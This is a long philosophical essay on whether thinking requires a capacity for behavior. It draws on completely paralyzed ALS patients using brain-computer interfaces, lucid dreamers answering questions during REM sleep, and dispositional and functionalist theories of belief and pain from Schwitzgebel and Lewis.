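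The man with the speller also counts against fading, but only to a limited extent, because he had been without communication for only about four months when he began to spell. We can learn little from his case about what happens after years. His success also partly fits the learning theory. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* describes his training as shaping, in which a task gets gradually harder, and emphasizes the link between a response and its effect. Someone who believes in fading could say his intentions had begun to weaken and the tone revived them by giving them effects again. But he changed the tone on his first attempt, before it could have taught him anything. He had to understand what the researchers wanted and try to do it, so he had not lost goal-directed thought by then.

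The theory itself also has a weakness, because many thoughts have effects inside the thinker. Someone who adds 17 and 25 gets an answer, and someone who recalls a favorite song may enjoy it. If results keep thinking going, these internal results may be enough, even for a person who will never tell anyone the answer.

Even if the theory is right, thought would depend on behavior only as people depend on oxygen. The theory also implies that thought outlasts movement for a while, because extinction takes time. An interface might prevent the fading without moving a muscle, so thought would need effects on the world, whether or not the thinker's body produced them. Fading would be a serious problem mainly for someone who had never moved, like the blocked child, because she would have had no chance to learn that her intentions could achieve anything. Studying patients who became paralyzed as adults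 cannot show whether she would think.

### Inner speech and the motor cortex

In their study of decoding imagined sentences, Kunz and colleagues tested one of the four participants only on single words. He was a 33-year-old man with ALS who could move only his eyes. The researchers asked him sometimes to try to say a word and sometimes only to imagine saying it. Neither produced visible movement, but the activity in his motor cortex was stronger when he tried. In all four participants, a further component of the activity, which the researchers call a "motor-intent" dimension, distinguished trying from imagining. The man's brain was apparently still preparing to speak, although his speech muscles could not respond.

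Imagined words produced much the same patterns as attempted words, only weaker. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, found that when eight people repeated syllables silently, activity in areas for speech increased when they made the inner voice sound louder. Watson was therefore right that talking to oneself is closely related to talking aloud, but he mistakenly looked for the connection in the muscles, when much of it is in the brain.

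Thinking isn't all inner speech either. Another of Kunz's participants, a woman with ALS who still had some use of her hands, memorized a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. While she was waiting to move, the researchers could decode the directions from a speech area of her motor cortex, probably because she was repeating words such as "up, right, up" to herself. They couldn't do this when she had to remember only one arrow or copy a drawing made of lines. They then told her to remember the arrows either as words or as a picture. The signal was stronger with words, but she remembered every sequence correctly both ways. A decoder for inner speech would have missed much of what she was thinking when she used pictures.

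### Is a brain signal behavior?

A defender of the capacity claim could say that the man with the speller does behave, because he writes. This seems right. A change in how fast his neurons fire happens inside him and doesn't count as behavior, but he chose the letters, and they appear outside him on the screen. When he asked for a beer, his family could give him one. Nobody denies that typing with fingers is behavior, and it also starts with activity in the motor cortex. The interface roughly takes the place of the nerves and fingers.

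The patient who answered questions in a scanner is a less clear case, since he produced nothing until researchers interpreted the images. But he imagined tennis to give an answer, so it is reasonable to say that he answered. When Kunz's participants silently counted shapes, they weren't trying to communicate, but the computer still picked up some of the numbers, which is more like noticing that someone is blushing. An output seems to count as a person's behavior in the fullest sense only if the person produces it to have some effect.

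If outputs of this kind are behavior, the defender can also say that a completely paralyzed person has a capacity for behavior even without an interface, because he would answer if someone connected him to a scanner. A scanner doesn't change anything in his brain, so he may lack an opportunity rather than an ability, as Ruth did when she was gagged.

This reply saves the capacity claim but makes it much weaker. It implies that a paralyzed patient in 1900 had the capacity to answer through a machine that nobody had invented. And if a machine only has to detect the thought, then a good enough machine could detect any thought that makes a physical difference to a brain, and the claim is almost as empty as it was when Skinner counted thinking as behavior. The defender can avoid this by requiring that the thinker be able to produce the signal on purpose. The claim would then exclude a creature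 whose thoughts simply came and went. But a creature that could picture a tennis court whenever it chose would meet the requirement even if it had never had a body, provided that something could detect the picturing. The claim now requires control over one's own thoughts rather than an ability to move or speak.

### What paralysis takes away

If the defender doesn't count possible machines, the question is whether paralyzed people keep their dispositions to move and speak. That depends on the cause of the paralysis. Curare blocks the signal from nerve to muscle but leaves both intact. Only the drug kept Smith from speaking, so his disposition to answer questions was masked rather than lost. His case refutes Watson's theory and the claim that a thought needs an accompanying movement, but not the claim that thinking requires a capacity for behavior.

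ALS, by contrast, kills the nerve cells that would carry a command to the muscles, and a patient would need new ones before he could move. Under Contessa's condition, removing a mask mustn't give the thing a new intrinsic property, so ALS removes the disposition to move rather than masking it. The same may be true of some brain-damaged patients who follow commands covertly, if they have lost the fibers that lead to the motor cortex.

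Kunz's participant who could move only his eyes is not disposed to speak unless someone repairs the connection from his motor cortex or builds a new one. His motor cortex is still disposed to send commands for speech, which might seem to support the opposite view, but issuing a command isn't the same as being disposed to carry it out. If someone tears the wiring out of a house, the light switches still click, but the house is no longer disposed to light up when someone presses them.

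The man with the speller is therefore one of the best candidates for a real person who could think without any capacity for behavior, at least during the months before the device worked. His later messages are behavior, but they are also evidence about that period. On day 107 he thanked Birbaumer and the team by name, so he had kept track of who was trying to help him. It is very hard to believe that he stopped thinking when his eyes failed and resumed only when the researchers turned on the tone.

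One can still question whether his case shows that thinking requires no capacity for behavior. Some embodied theories of mind allow that he could go on thinking because he had learned to think while he could move. A more immediate doubt is that he may still have been able to move his eyes a little on purpose. When Chaudhary and colleagues analyzed the recordings made after his eye-based system had failed, they found that his eye movements still differed slightly between "yes" and "no". The difference showed up only over tens of attempts and varied from session to session, so he couldn't use it to communicate. But the researchers accept that more sensitive measurements might have revealed some voluntary control. If he had such control, he still had a capacity for behavior.

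## Dreaming

Healthy people also spend part of every night almost completely paralyzed. During rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the brain's electrical activity resembles that of a waking brain, but most muscles go slack. This condition, called REM atonia, spares the eyes. People who wake from REM sleep usually say they were dreaming. If dreams are experiences that occur during sleep, as they seem to be, then people routinely think and feel with hardly any outward sign.

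Most philosophers and psychologists have believed that dreams are experiences we have while asleep. Descartes thought that a geometer could discover a proof in his sleep and that the proof would be as good as any other. But Malcolm argued that people have no thoughts while they are asleep.

### Malcolm's argument

Malcolm (1959), in *Dreaming*, started from the sentence "I am asleep". His argument has five steps:

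1. Nobody can assert that they are asleep, because anything that showed they were making an assertion would show that they were awake.
2. Nobody can silently judge that they are asleep either, because nothing could show that they understood what they were judging.
3. The same is true of any other judgment that someone might make while asleep.
4. The same is true of thoughts, feelings and all other mental occurrences, except dreams themselves.
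5. So dreams are not thoughts or experiences that people have during sleep. The criterion of having dreamed is that a person tells a dream on waking up.

To support the first step, Malcolm imagined a court deciding whether a man was asleep at a certain time. Nobody would offer as evidence that the man had said "I am asleep" at that time. It would be just as absurd to suspect him of lying. A person can utter the words, as he can utter "I am dead", but he can't use them to make a claim.

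People make many judgments that they never express, so a sleeper might judge that he is asleep even if he can't tell anyone. Malcolm asked in reply how we could find out that the sleeper understood the words "I am asleep" as a description of his own state. We would have to know that he said them to himself while asleep and that he was aware of saying them, but whatever showed that he was aware would also show that he was awake. His report the next morning wouldn't settle the question, because we could believe it only if we already assumed that he could recognize when he was asleep, which is what we wanted to establish.

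Malcolm did not deny that people dream and remember their dreams. He wrote that someone who sleeps soundly for an hour and then tells a dream did, in the ordinary sense, dream during that sleep. But in his view, having certain thoughts in a dream does not imply having them while asleep, just as climbing a mountain in a dream does not imply climbing one while asleep. He also thought it made no sense to ask exactly how long a dream lasted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* illustrates this with a man who dreams that he runs a mile and times himself at 3.4 minutes; nobody could check whether the stopwatch in the dream was running at half speed.

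The argument relies on a link between thought and behavior that resembles the capacity claim. Malcolm could allow that waking people have silent thoughts because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* explains, they could have communicated them. A sleeper couldn't have communicated his thoughts while remaining asleep. But the capacity claim requires less, since a dreamer satisfies it if he would describe the dream if woken. So one can hold that thought requires a capacity for behavior and still accept that people think in their sleep.

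The stricter requirement is also doubtful. *Malcolm on dreaming* (1971), a University of British Columbia thesis, compares the sleeper to a stoic. Perhaps someone who shows an experience can't count as sound asleep, but they can't count as stoical either, and we don't conclude that stoics have no experiences.

Malcolm also argued, more briefly, that being asleep simply means not being conscious. The philosopher David Rosenthal distinguishes two uses of "conscious", which helps to answer this argument. A creature is conscious when it is awake and responds to its surroundings, whereas a mental state is conscious when someone experiences it. Sleep may exclude the first kind of consciousness by definition, but Malcolm needs a further argument to show that a creature that is unconscious in this sense can't experience anything.

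### Can new evidence be about dreams?

Malcolm wrote just after researchers had linked dreaming to REM sleep. He thought that anyone who used eye movements or brain activity to decide when people dream had replaced the ordinary concept of dreaming with a new one. He pointed out that if REM sleep were the criterion, people would need someone to tell them, when they woke up, whether they had dreamed.

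Putnam replied much as he had about pain and polio. If doctors discovered that a virus causes multiple sclerosis and began to test for the virus, they would still be talking about the same disease. He thought scientists who find new ways to tell when people are dreaming are likewise still talking about dreams.

Later sleep research supports Putnam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), people report a dream after about 82 percent of awakenings from REM sleep and after 43 percent of awakenings from non-REM sleep. Many researchers now believe that dreams occur in every stage of sleep. They could not have discovered this if they had redefined dreaming as what happens in REM sleep.

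Thomas Nagel thought that Malcolm's argument would prove little even if it succeeded. It might show that we don't apply the word "experience" to sleepers, but this fact about a word doesn't imply that nothing goes on in our minds while we dream.

### Dennett's cassettes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Putnam that evidence could settle whether dreams are experiences, but he thought dream reports couldn't. In the 1970s he suggested that the brain might compose dreams without the sleeper experiencing anything, then insert them into memory on waking, like a cassette into a player. The person would wake seeming to remember an experience that never happened.

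Dennett was impressed by dreams that build up to an event in the bedroom. In the 19th century, Alfred Maury described a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution at the guillotine. He woke to find that his headboard had fallen on his neck. If he had been dreaming for some time, it is puzzling that the plot was already leading to a beheading before the headboard fell. The puzzle disappears if his brain supplied the whole story as he woke, with an ending to match.

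The cassette theory also assumes less than the ordinary view. Both assume a process that composes dreams, but the ordinary view adds that the sleeper experiences them.

Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, offers a less drastic explanation of dreams like Maury's. She argues that people do have experiences during sleep but often rework them into a better story as they wake up and describe them. Maury may have been dreaming about something else, or about the Revolution without a guillotine.

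Sleepers could still think even if Dennett was right, because composing a story about the French Revolution looks like a kind of thinking, whether or not it is conscious. The cassette theory is mainly a challenge to the idea that dreamers have conscious thoughts at the time they seem to remember having them.

### Signals from lucid dreamers

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that they are dreaming. Keith Hearne and Stephen LaBerge separately realized that such a dreamer might be able to send a message with their eyes, which escape the paralysis of REM sleep. PsyPost's *Dreaming breakthrough* (2024) describes how the researchers and dreamers agreed in advance on a signal, such as looking from left to right three times, to be given as soon as the dreamers realized they were dreaming. The dreamers gave the signal while recordings showed that they were in REM sleep. Hearne reported his results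 in 1978 and LaBerge in 1981.

A lucid dreamer who gives this signal is telling the researchers "I am dreaming", which is very close to what Malcolm said nobody could assert. Rosen considers whether the eye movements could be automatic, since the dreamers had practiced them. She finds this implausible because the signals go together with reports of lucid dreams, whereas a habit could show up in any period of sleep. She also thinks Dennett's theory can't explain the signals, because a memory inserted at waking can't have caused someone to move their eyes in the agreed way several minutes earlier.

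Researchers have also used signals to time dreams. A lucid dreamer can signal at the beginning and end of an action, and the researchers can measure the interval with an ordinary clock. Some actions take slightly longer in lucid dreams than in waking life. So at least for these dreams, it makes sense to ask how long something took, and the answer doesn't depend on a clock within the dream.

Malcolm would probably have said that people who signal are not sound asleep. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* raises a similar doubt, arguing that signaling almost always involves some arousal, in which the dreamer regains part of a waking person's control over movement. This may be right, and sleep may be a matter of degree. But the signalers were dreaming, most of their muscles were slack, and they remembered an instruction and carried it out. If that is incompatible with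 sound sleep, then people can dream without being soundly asleep, and Malcolm's argument doesn't apply to all dreams.

### Answering questions during a dream

A prearranged signal carries very little information, and the dreamer knows beforehand what it will be. Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, tested whether dreamers could answer questions they had not heard before. Four laboratories, in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands, studied 36 people. Depending on the laboratory, the researchers spoke the questions, flashed them in Morse code or tapped the sleeper. The dreamers answered by moving their eyes or tensing facial muscles.

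One dreamer was a 19-year-old American who had had only two lucid dreams before. He signaled that he was dreaming, and the researchers asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes from left to right twice. They repeated the question and he gave the same answer. When he woke up, he said he had been inside his favorite video game and remembered the problem.

The researchers counted only trials that followed a signal of lucidity and that at least two of three independent experts classified as REM sleep. They also asked questions during REM sleep when the sleeper neither gave a signal nor later reported a lucid dream.

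| State of the sleeper | Questions | Correct | Incorrect | Unclear | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid dream | 158 | 29 | 5 | 28 | 96 |
| Other REM sleep | 379 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 366 |

Dreamers answered only 18 percent of the questions correctly, but they were probably not guessing. The arithmetic problems had at least four possible answers, so guessing would have produced many more wrong answers than right ones. The low rate is weak evidence of how well dreamers think, because in most trials they did not respond and may not have heard the question.

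The results depend heavily on a few people. All 29 correct answers came from six of the 36 participants, and 21 came from one man, a 20-year-old with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day and often enter REM sleep quickly. Without him, the success rate falls to 8 out of 93, or about 9 percent. But one sleeper who can subtract 6 from 8 is enough to show that a sleeper can think, and because four laboratories had successes, a mistake in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

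The man with narcolepsy described thinking in a dream especially well. He dreamed he was at a party and heard the researchers' voices from outside, like a film narrator's. When they asked whether he spoke Spanish, he hesitated, because he knew some but wasn't fluent. He decided to answer no and went back to the party.

Some participants woke up remembering a different problem from the one they had heard, or a different answer from the one they had given. Malcolm held that it makes no sense to say someone misremembers a dream, because nothing except the report could show what the dream was. Here the researchers had a recording of the answer, so they could tell that the person's memory of it was wrong.

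In later work, dreamers have also described what they were experiencing. The Bial Foundation's *Can we understand what is unfolding inside the dreaming mind* describes a study in which 13 frequent lucid dreamers, nine of them without narcolepsy, sniffed in patterns to report whether their eyes were open or closed in the dream and whether they could see anything. In *Two-way communication in lucid dreaming using Electrical Muscle Stimulation (EMS)*, a Swiss group, Peters, Kummer and Erlacher, tried to communicate with four lucid dreamers by stimulating their muscles and having them count.

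In Daily Sabah's *US researchers claim communication between people while dreaming*, Michael Raduga, chief executive of the California sleep-technology company REMspace, makes the bolder claim of communication from one dreamer to another. In the company's paper, *Server-Human Communication in Lucid Dreams*, Raduga and Shashkov (2026) report that a computer communicated successfully with dreamers in six cases, a third of the total. Two of these involved passing a message between participants after a delay, so the dreamers were not having a conversation. In four other cases, people responded to signals they had only dreamed. This is a company's account of its own technology, and Konkoly's study is much better evidence that dreamers can understand and answer a message.

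All these dreamers showed their thoughts by moving their eyes or faces or by changing how they breathed. They are therefore counterexamples to Malcolm's view of sleep, but not to the claim that a thinker must have some capacity for behavior.

### People who don't know they are dreaming

Most dreamers don't know they are dreaming, so they have no reason to send a signal. But some still respond to sounds. Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*, played real and invented words to 27 people with narcolepsy and 21 without it while they napped. Participants had to smile three times for one kind of word and frown three times for the other.

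During non-lucid REM sleep, people with narcolepsy responded to 34 percent of the words. When there was no word, they made similar movements only 1.4 percent of the time. Their responses were typically right about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People without narcolepsy responded to 6.5 percent of words in REM sleep, too few for the researchers to measure their accuracy. They responded to 4.7 percent of words in N2, a stage of non-REM sleep, and those responses were typically right about 84 percent of the time.

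When participants had responded during a nap, they later remembered doing the task in 76 percent of cases if they had had a lucid dream, but in only about 16 percent if they had not. Many of them could have learned from the recordings that they had sorted words in their sleep. This does not seem absurd, although Malcolm thought it absurd that people might have to learn from someone else whether they had dreamed.

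But this isn't good evidence that ordinary dreams are experiences. The participants were responding to sounds in the room, and the brain might sort words without conscious thought. When participants responded during lucid dreams, Türker and colleagues found a pattern of brain activity that often accompanies conscious perception, but they didn't establish this for the other responses.

Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026) came closer to the content of ordinary dreams in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*. They played sounds that they had linked to particular puzzles. According to PsyPost's *Scientists use dream engineering to boost creative problem solving during REM sleep*, the sounds influenced both lucid and non-lucid dreams. The sounds doubled the puzzle success rate of 12 participants whose dreams they strongly influenced.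 Some people answered a sound by sniffing, woke up with no memory of a dream, and still often solved the puzzle. These results suggest that people can make progress on a problem in an ordinary dream, though the participants may instead have made it unconsciously while dreaming of something else.

The main evidence about ordinary dreams is still what people say when they wake up. Windt (2013) defends such reports as evidence of experience during sleep, at least when trained people give them immediately after waking in a laboratory. Rosen is more doubtful about their details. She discusses a man who talked in his sleep about paying a small charge to see a film of his past, then woke and reported a dream about such a theater. But the researchers had used hypnosis to make him talk more, which might have affected his memory, and in other cases they interpreted mumbled words to fit the report.

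There is also good reason to think that ordinary dreams are experiences, as lucid ones are. People often become lucid partway through a dream. The American participant was in a parking lot at night, then suddenly in his video game in daylight, and only then thought that he was probably dreaming. It is hard to see what he could have been thinking about if he had experienced nothing until that moment. This inference doesn't prove that every dream is an experience, but it is much more plausible than the idea that experience starts only when a dreamer becomes suspicious.

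Dreamers are thinking even if, as some philosophers hold, they only imagine things and don't believe them. Picturing a room while awake is an example of occurrent thought, so picturing one while asleep is too.

### When the paralysis fails

In people with REM sleep behavior disorder, the muscles don't go slack as they should. While still in REM sleep, these people may run or fight off an attacker who isn't there, and the dreams they report afterward often match what they did. In the 1960s, the French physiologist Michel Jouvet and his colleagues produced similar behavior in cats by damaging a part of the brainstem that normally keeps them still in REM sleep. The cats got up in their sleep and behaved as if stalking or attacking prey.

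This suggests that ordinary dreamers are disposed to do what they dream of doing, and that REM atonia masks the disposition, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. Brain scans of lucid dreamers provide further evidence. *The new science of sleep* describes an experiment in which people signaled with their eyes that they were about to clench a hand in their dream. Their brain activity resembled that of people who were really clenching a hand.

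REM atonia is built into the sleeper's body, but it is temporary, and the sleeper needs no new nerves or muscles to move again. If any built-in feature can mask a capacity for behavior, REM atonia probably does.

It is harder to show that all healthy dreamers have such dispositions. People with the disorder may differ from other sleepers in more than their muscle tone, and a cat can't tell anyone what it dreamed. Researchers can test the idea by looking at muscles that the paralysis affects less. If a healthy dreamer is disposed to act out a dream and only the paralysis prevents it, the activity of these muscles should match the dream.

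People's movements in REM sleep often don't match their dreams. The paralysis is weaker in the face than in the limbs, but *Affect Across the Wake-Sleep Cycle* reports that healthy people's facial expressions in REM sleep don't necessarily match the emotions in their dreams. The eyes hardly seem to be paralyzed. Early studies suggested that they follow events in the dream, for example moving up and down when someone dreams of throwing a basketball. Rosen notes that these studies were small and that later ones failed to reproduce their results. Eye movements match the dream best in lucid dreams, when people move their eyes on purpose.

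People may misreport their dreams, in which case a mismatch proves little. Or perhaps only some dreams, such as those about running and fighting, come with a strong disposition to move. The evidence for masked dispositions is stronger in those dreams than in dreams generally.

The disorder also bears on whether dreamers have beliefs. The philosopher Jonathan Ichikawa argues that if believing means being disposed to act, then what we call beliefs in dreams aren't beliefs, because they don't lead to action. But a man who punches the air because he dreams that someone is attacking him seems to be acting on something very like a belief. Ichikawa could answer that people also act on what they merely imagine, as children do when they pretend. He also points out that dreamers drop their supposed beliefs without any reason to change their minds, which is unusual for beliefs.

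Many dreams contain nothing to act out. Suppose a woman dreams that she is lying on the grass, looking at the clouds and trying to remember a name. If her muscles regained their tone, she might go on lying still. If someone woke her, she would probably describe the dream, so her thinking could still affect her behavior. But waking her would end the dream, so it would do more than unmask a disposition she was already about to exercise. Her report would also depend on her memory, as the surgical patient's did.

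People forget most of their dreams, but they may still have been able to report them at the time. If someone had woken the woman while she was looking at the clouds, she might have remembered a dream that was gone by morning. The hardest case would be a quiet dream that she would forget as she woke. She would have no disposition to act it out or report it. She would still get up if an alarm rang, so she would not be a thinker without any capacity for behavior. But she would have had a thought that she was never disposed to show, which would refute the stronger claim that every thought must be one the thinker could show in behavior. Nobody could confirm such a dream by asking her, so the evidence for it would have to come from her brain activity and from the dream's similarity to those people do remember.

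## Inner dispositions and the behavior of one's kind

The woman watching clouds in her dream may have had no disposition to show anyone what she was thinking, but she had inner dispositions. For example, she would probably have felt relieved if the name she was trying to remember had come to her. A philosopher who explains the mind in terms of dispositions could count inner ones like this and stop insisting on behavior. Or the philosopher could keep the link with behavior but look for it in other people. Perhaps a paralyzed man is in pain because he is in the state that makes most human beings wince. On both approaches, he can have a mind even though he can't do anything.

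### Believing there is beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, counts inner dispositions. He holds that each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people ordinarily associate with it, and that to believe something is to match its stereotype well enough. In his main example, Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. The stereotype includes three kinds of disposition:

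- Behavioral dispositions are dispositions to speak and act. Joe will say that there is beer in the fridge, go there when he wants one, and offer a beer to a thirsty guest.
- Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences. Joe will sometimes say to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and he will feel surprised if he opens the door and finds none.
- Cognitive dispositions are dispositions to enter other mental states, for example by drawing conclusions. Joe will conclude that there is beer in the house.

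No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having the belief. Someone with all of them has it, and someone with none of them doesn't. For people in between, whether they have it depends on how many of the dispositions they have, how central those are to the stereotype, and why we are asking.

Suppose Joe develops ALS and can no longer speak, walk or hand anyone a beer. He still tells himself that there is beer in the fridge, and he would still be surprised to learn there was none. A logical behaviorist who accepts that Joe has lost his dispositions to behave must say he has lost the belief too. Someone who simply counted dispositions might say he now half believes it. Schwitzgebel would say Joe believes it as fully as ever, because physical incapacity excuses a person from behaving as the stereotype requires. He gives the same answer about Putnam's super-spartans, who have a reason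 not to show their pain, and about Strawson's Weather Watchers, who can't act at all.

Comparing Joe with someone who really does half-believe something supports this answer. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Geraldine, sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but feels suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. We hesitate to say what she believes because her dispositions conflict, whereas Joe's remaining dispositions all fit the belief that there is beer in the fridge.

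Allowing excuses need not make the account empty, even though allowing unlimited masks did that to the capacity claim. A rock can't speak either, so perhaps it has an excuse for never mentioning the beer, but it also lacks the inner dispositions, and its inability to move doesn't excuse that. Schwitzgebel doubts that any general rule separates good excuses from bad ones. He thinks we have to judge intuitively which failures matter, and that the answer can depend on our purpose. If we want to know how well Joe's tongue works, for example, his paralysis doesn't excuse his silence.

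Some attitudes would survive paralysis less easily than Joe's belief. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) extends the account to attitudes of every kind, including valuing one's marriage. This involves feeling alarmed if one's spouse seems to be losing interest, but also spending time resolving tensions and being willing to compromise one's career. Schwitzgebel suggests that love may even require tendencies that a person has actually shown. A man paralyzed after twenty years of marriage can still value it, but it is harder to say what valuing a marriage would consist of in someone who had never been able to do anything for anyone.

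Schwitzgebel uses an imaginary woman, Andi, to argue against the view that a belief is a sentence stored in the brain, a view that would avoid all talk of dispositions. A future brain scanner finds a stored sentence in Andi's brain that means that giraffes are born six feet tall. But if asked, she would say they are probably no more than three feet tall at birth, and she would be surprised to hear otherwise. Most people would deny that she believes giraffes are born six feet tall. This is a good reason to think that having a belief depends on what a person is disposed to say, think and feel, but not that dispositions to say things are required.

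Schwitzgebel isn't trying to explain belief without mental words, so the circularity objection doesn't apply to him, but he leaves open what surprise is. If nothing could feel surprise without some capacity for behavior, Joe's belief would depend on that capacity too.

### What silent speech is

A theory of mind should explain what sort of thing happens when Joe silently tells himself that there is beer in the fridge. Schlosser argues that behaviorists can't explain this, because they recognize only dispositions and the overt behavior that manifests them. A silent sentence isn't a disposition, because it occurs at a particular time, and it isn't overt behavior. Mental images raise the same problem.

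Schlosser directs the objection at anyone who tries to explain the mind without inner representations, which are states inside a thinker that stand for things. Some recent philosophers who take this approach suggest that inner speech re-enacts speaking aloud and that mental imagery re-enacts seeing. Schlosser asks what form the re-enactment takes. Inner speech can't be overt speech, because nobody makes a sound. If seeing is direct contact with an object, imagery can't be seeing, because the object isn't there. Functionalists can easily answer that an inner representation has become active.

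His opponents could reply that a re-enactment is an event in the brain. The recordings by Kunz and colleagues suggest that in inner speech the brain may repeat part of what it does when a person speaks. This doesn't help logical behaviorists, because a brain event isn't behavior. Other opponents of inner representations could identify silent speech with this event, but they would still have to explain what makes it a thought about beer.

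Schwitzgebel is less exposed to the objection. He counts conscious experiences among the manifestations of a belief, and although he denies that having a belief consists in storing a representation, he regards theories of inner representation as useful for other purposes. He also suggests calling the passing event a "judgment" and keeping "belief" for the standing attitude. His account therefore has room for Joe's silent sentence, though it covers Joe's beliefs more fully than his occurrent thoughts.

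### Mad pain and Martian pain

Functionalists allow inner states, but they still define pain partly by wincing and moaning, and a completely paralyzed person does neither. David Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) offers a way to count such a person as being in pain while still defining pain by what it causes.

Lewis imagined a madman and a Martian. The madman is human and has the brain state we have when we are in pain, but exercise causes it, and it helps him concentrate. The Martian reacts to injury as we do but has no human brain states. When someone pinches him, cavities in his feet inflate, which makes him groan and try to get away. Lewis thought both could be in pain. Defining pain as whatever plays the pain role in a given individual would exclude the madman, and defining it as a human brain state would exclude the Martian.

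Lewis's solution was to define pain for a whole population. As Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets it out, the definition has two parts:

*A state S counts as pain for a population P if and only if S nearly always has the causes and effects of the pain role when it occurs in members of P.*

*X is in pain if and only if X is in a state that is pain for the appropriate population.*

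In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott applies the definition to George, who is totally paralyzed. Injury puts George into the usual brain state, but the state has none of its usual effects on his behavior. He still meets the definition, because the state has those effects in most human beings, and George is human.

*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) extends the approach to beliefs and desires. Lewis compares a person to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state counts as storing the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does. If a defect in one calculator keeps the state from doing what it should, Lewis thinks we would still be right to say that the number is in the register. Similarly, a man named Karl might believe that he is a fool by being in the state that plays the role of this belief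 in other people, even if it doesn't play that role in him.

If the causal roles that define mental states include behavior, Lewis's view implies the kind claim. An individual can have a mental state without any disposition to behave, but such cases must be rare within the kind. Lewis's view is more generous to paralyzed people than Schwitzgebel's, because it also allows the state to lack its usual inner effects.

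### Which kind, and what if there is none?

Whether George is in pain depends on which population is the appropriate one. Lewis gave four considerations in favor of a population: it is the human population, it includes the individual in question, that individual is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species. For George, the human population meets three of these and the population of paralyzed people meets only two, so he is in pain.

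The trouble starts with someone who is both foreign and unusual. Alward's example is a mad Martian, but a paralyzed one raises the same difficulty:

| Population | Human? | Does she belong to it? | Is she typical of it? | Natural kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paralyzed Martians | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Each population has two considerations in its favor, but she counts as being in pain when her feet inflate only if she is compared with Martians. Alward tries weighting the considerations differently and finds that different cases require opposite weightings. A robot should be compared with other robots of its design, which aren't a natural kind, so being typical has to count for more than being human. But if human beings belonged to a wider biological family, and in most of that family our pain state did what it does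 in the madman, being human would have to count for more than being typical for him to be compared with other people.

One repair is to consider only populations that the individual belongs to. The robot is then no problem, because it was never human. The paralyzed Martian is in pain as long as a population's being a natural kind counts for more than her being typical of it. But this doesn't help if she belongs to two natural kinds, a species in which inflated feet cause groaning and a wider family in which they usually don't. Lewis accepted that there may be no definite answer in such cases. That is tolerable for some of Karl's beliefs, but it is hard to accept that the Martian neither definitely hurts nor definitely doesn't, just because biologists can classify her in two ways.

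Lewis said that we should interpret a creature with no others of its kind by itself, but he included what it does at other times and what it would do in different circumstances. If such a creature became paralyzed last year, its past behavior can therefore settle what its states are. If it has never moved, we have only the circumstances in which it might have moved, and we must decide which of those count. Unlimited masks raised the same difficulty for the capacity claim. Lewis also admitted that human brains might differ so much that Karl is, in effect, the only one of his kind. Other people's behavior would then do little to settle what George's states are.

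Many people will object that George's pain can't depend on what happens in anyone else. Suppose a disease paralyzed nearly everyone on Earth. Most people in George's brain state would no longer wince, so it might seem that his pain would stop, though nothing in him had changed. Lewis could reply that people as they were before the disease, and as they would have been without it, still count. But he conceded the general point. He wanted to say both that a mental state can fail to play its role in some individuals and that it is intrinsic to the person who has it. He saw no acceptable way to respect both ideas "in their full strength".

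The objection is strongest when it concerns how the state feels. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) replies to critics who say that such theories leave out the fact that pain is a feeling. He agrees that it is one, and argues that a theory of which states are pain is already a theory of which states feel painful. But this reply makes the consequence harder to accept, because it implies that how George feels depends partly on other people.

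Elliott raises a more technical problem. Call the usual human pain state P and the usual pleasure state Q. Define a contrived state that George is in when he is in Q, and that everyone else is in when they are in P. This contrived state plays the pain role in the human population almost exactly as well as P does, because one person makes almost no difference to what is typical of billions. If only statistics matter, nothing determines whether George is in pain when he is in P or when he is in Q. Elliott doesn't conclude that functionalism is false, and one remedy he discusses is to prefer natural states to contrived ones. This seems reasonable, since no scientist would take the contrived state seriously.

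### Disabling a part that Sam isn't using

In 1994, the philosopher Michael Antony presented a case that challenges any theory on which a state is pain because of what it is disposed to cause in the person who has it. Bartlett revives the argument in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*. Sam starts to feel pain when a certain region of his brain becomes active. A signal sets off toward another region, which would make him plan to find some aspirin, but an imaginary device disables that region when the signal is halfway there.

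Sam's pain region is as active as before, but its activity can no longer cause him to plan anything. If a state must be disposed to cause such planning to be pain, Sam's pain ends at that moment. Antony found this incredible because the planning region wasn't doing anything yet, and he thought that interfering with an idle part of a system can't change what it is experiencing at the time.

The argument requires only two sets of brain regions that could be disabled separately, so it does not matter that the brain has no single region for pain or for planning. Doctors can already shut down half of a brain temporarily by injecting a drug into an artery in the neck, and Antony's device is a more precise version of this. The device could disable every connection that is essential according to the theory, so it is no objection that pain can survive the loss of one.

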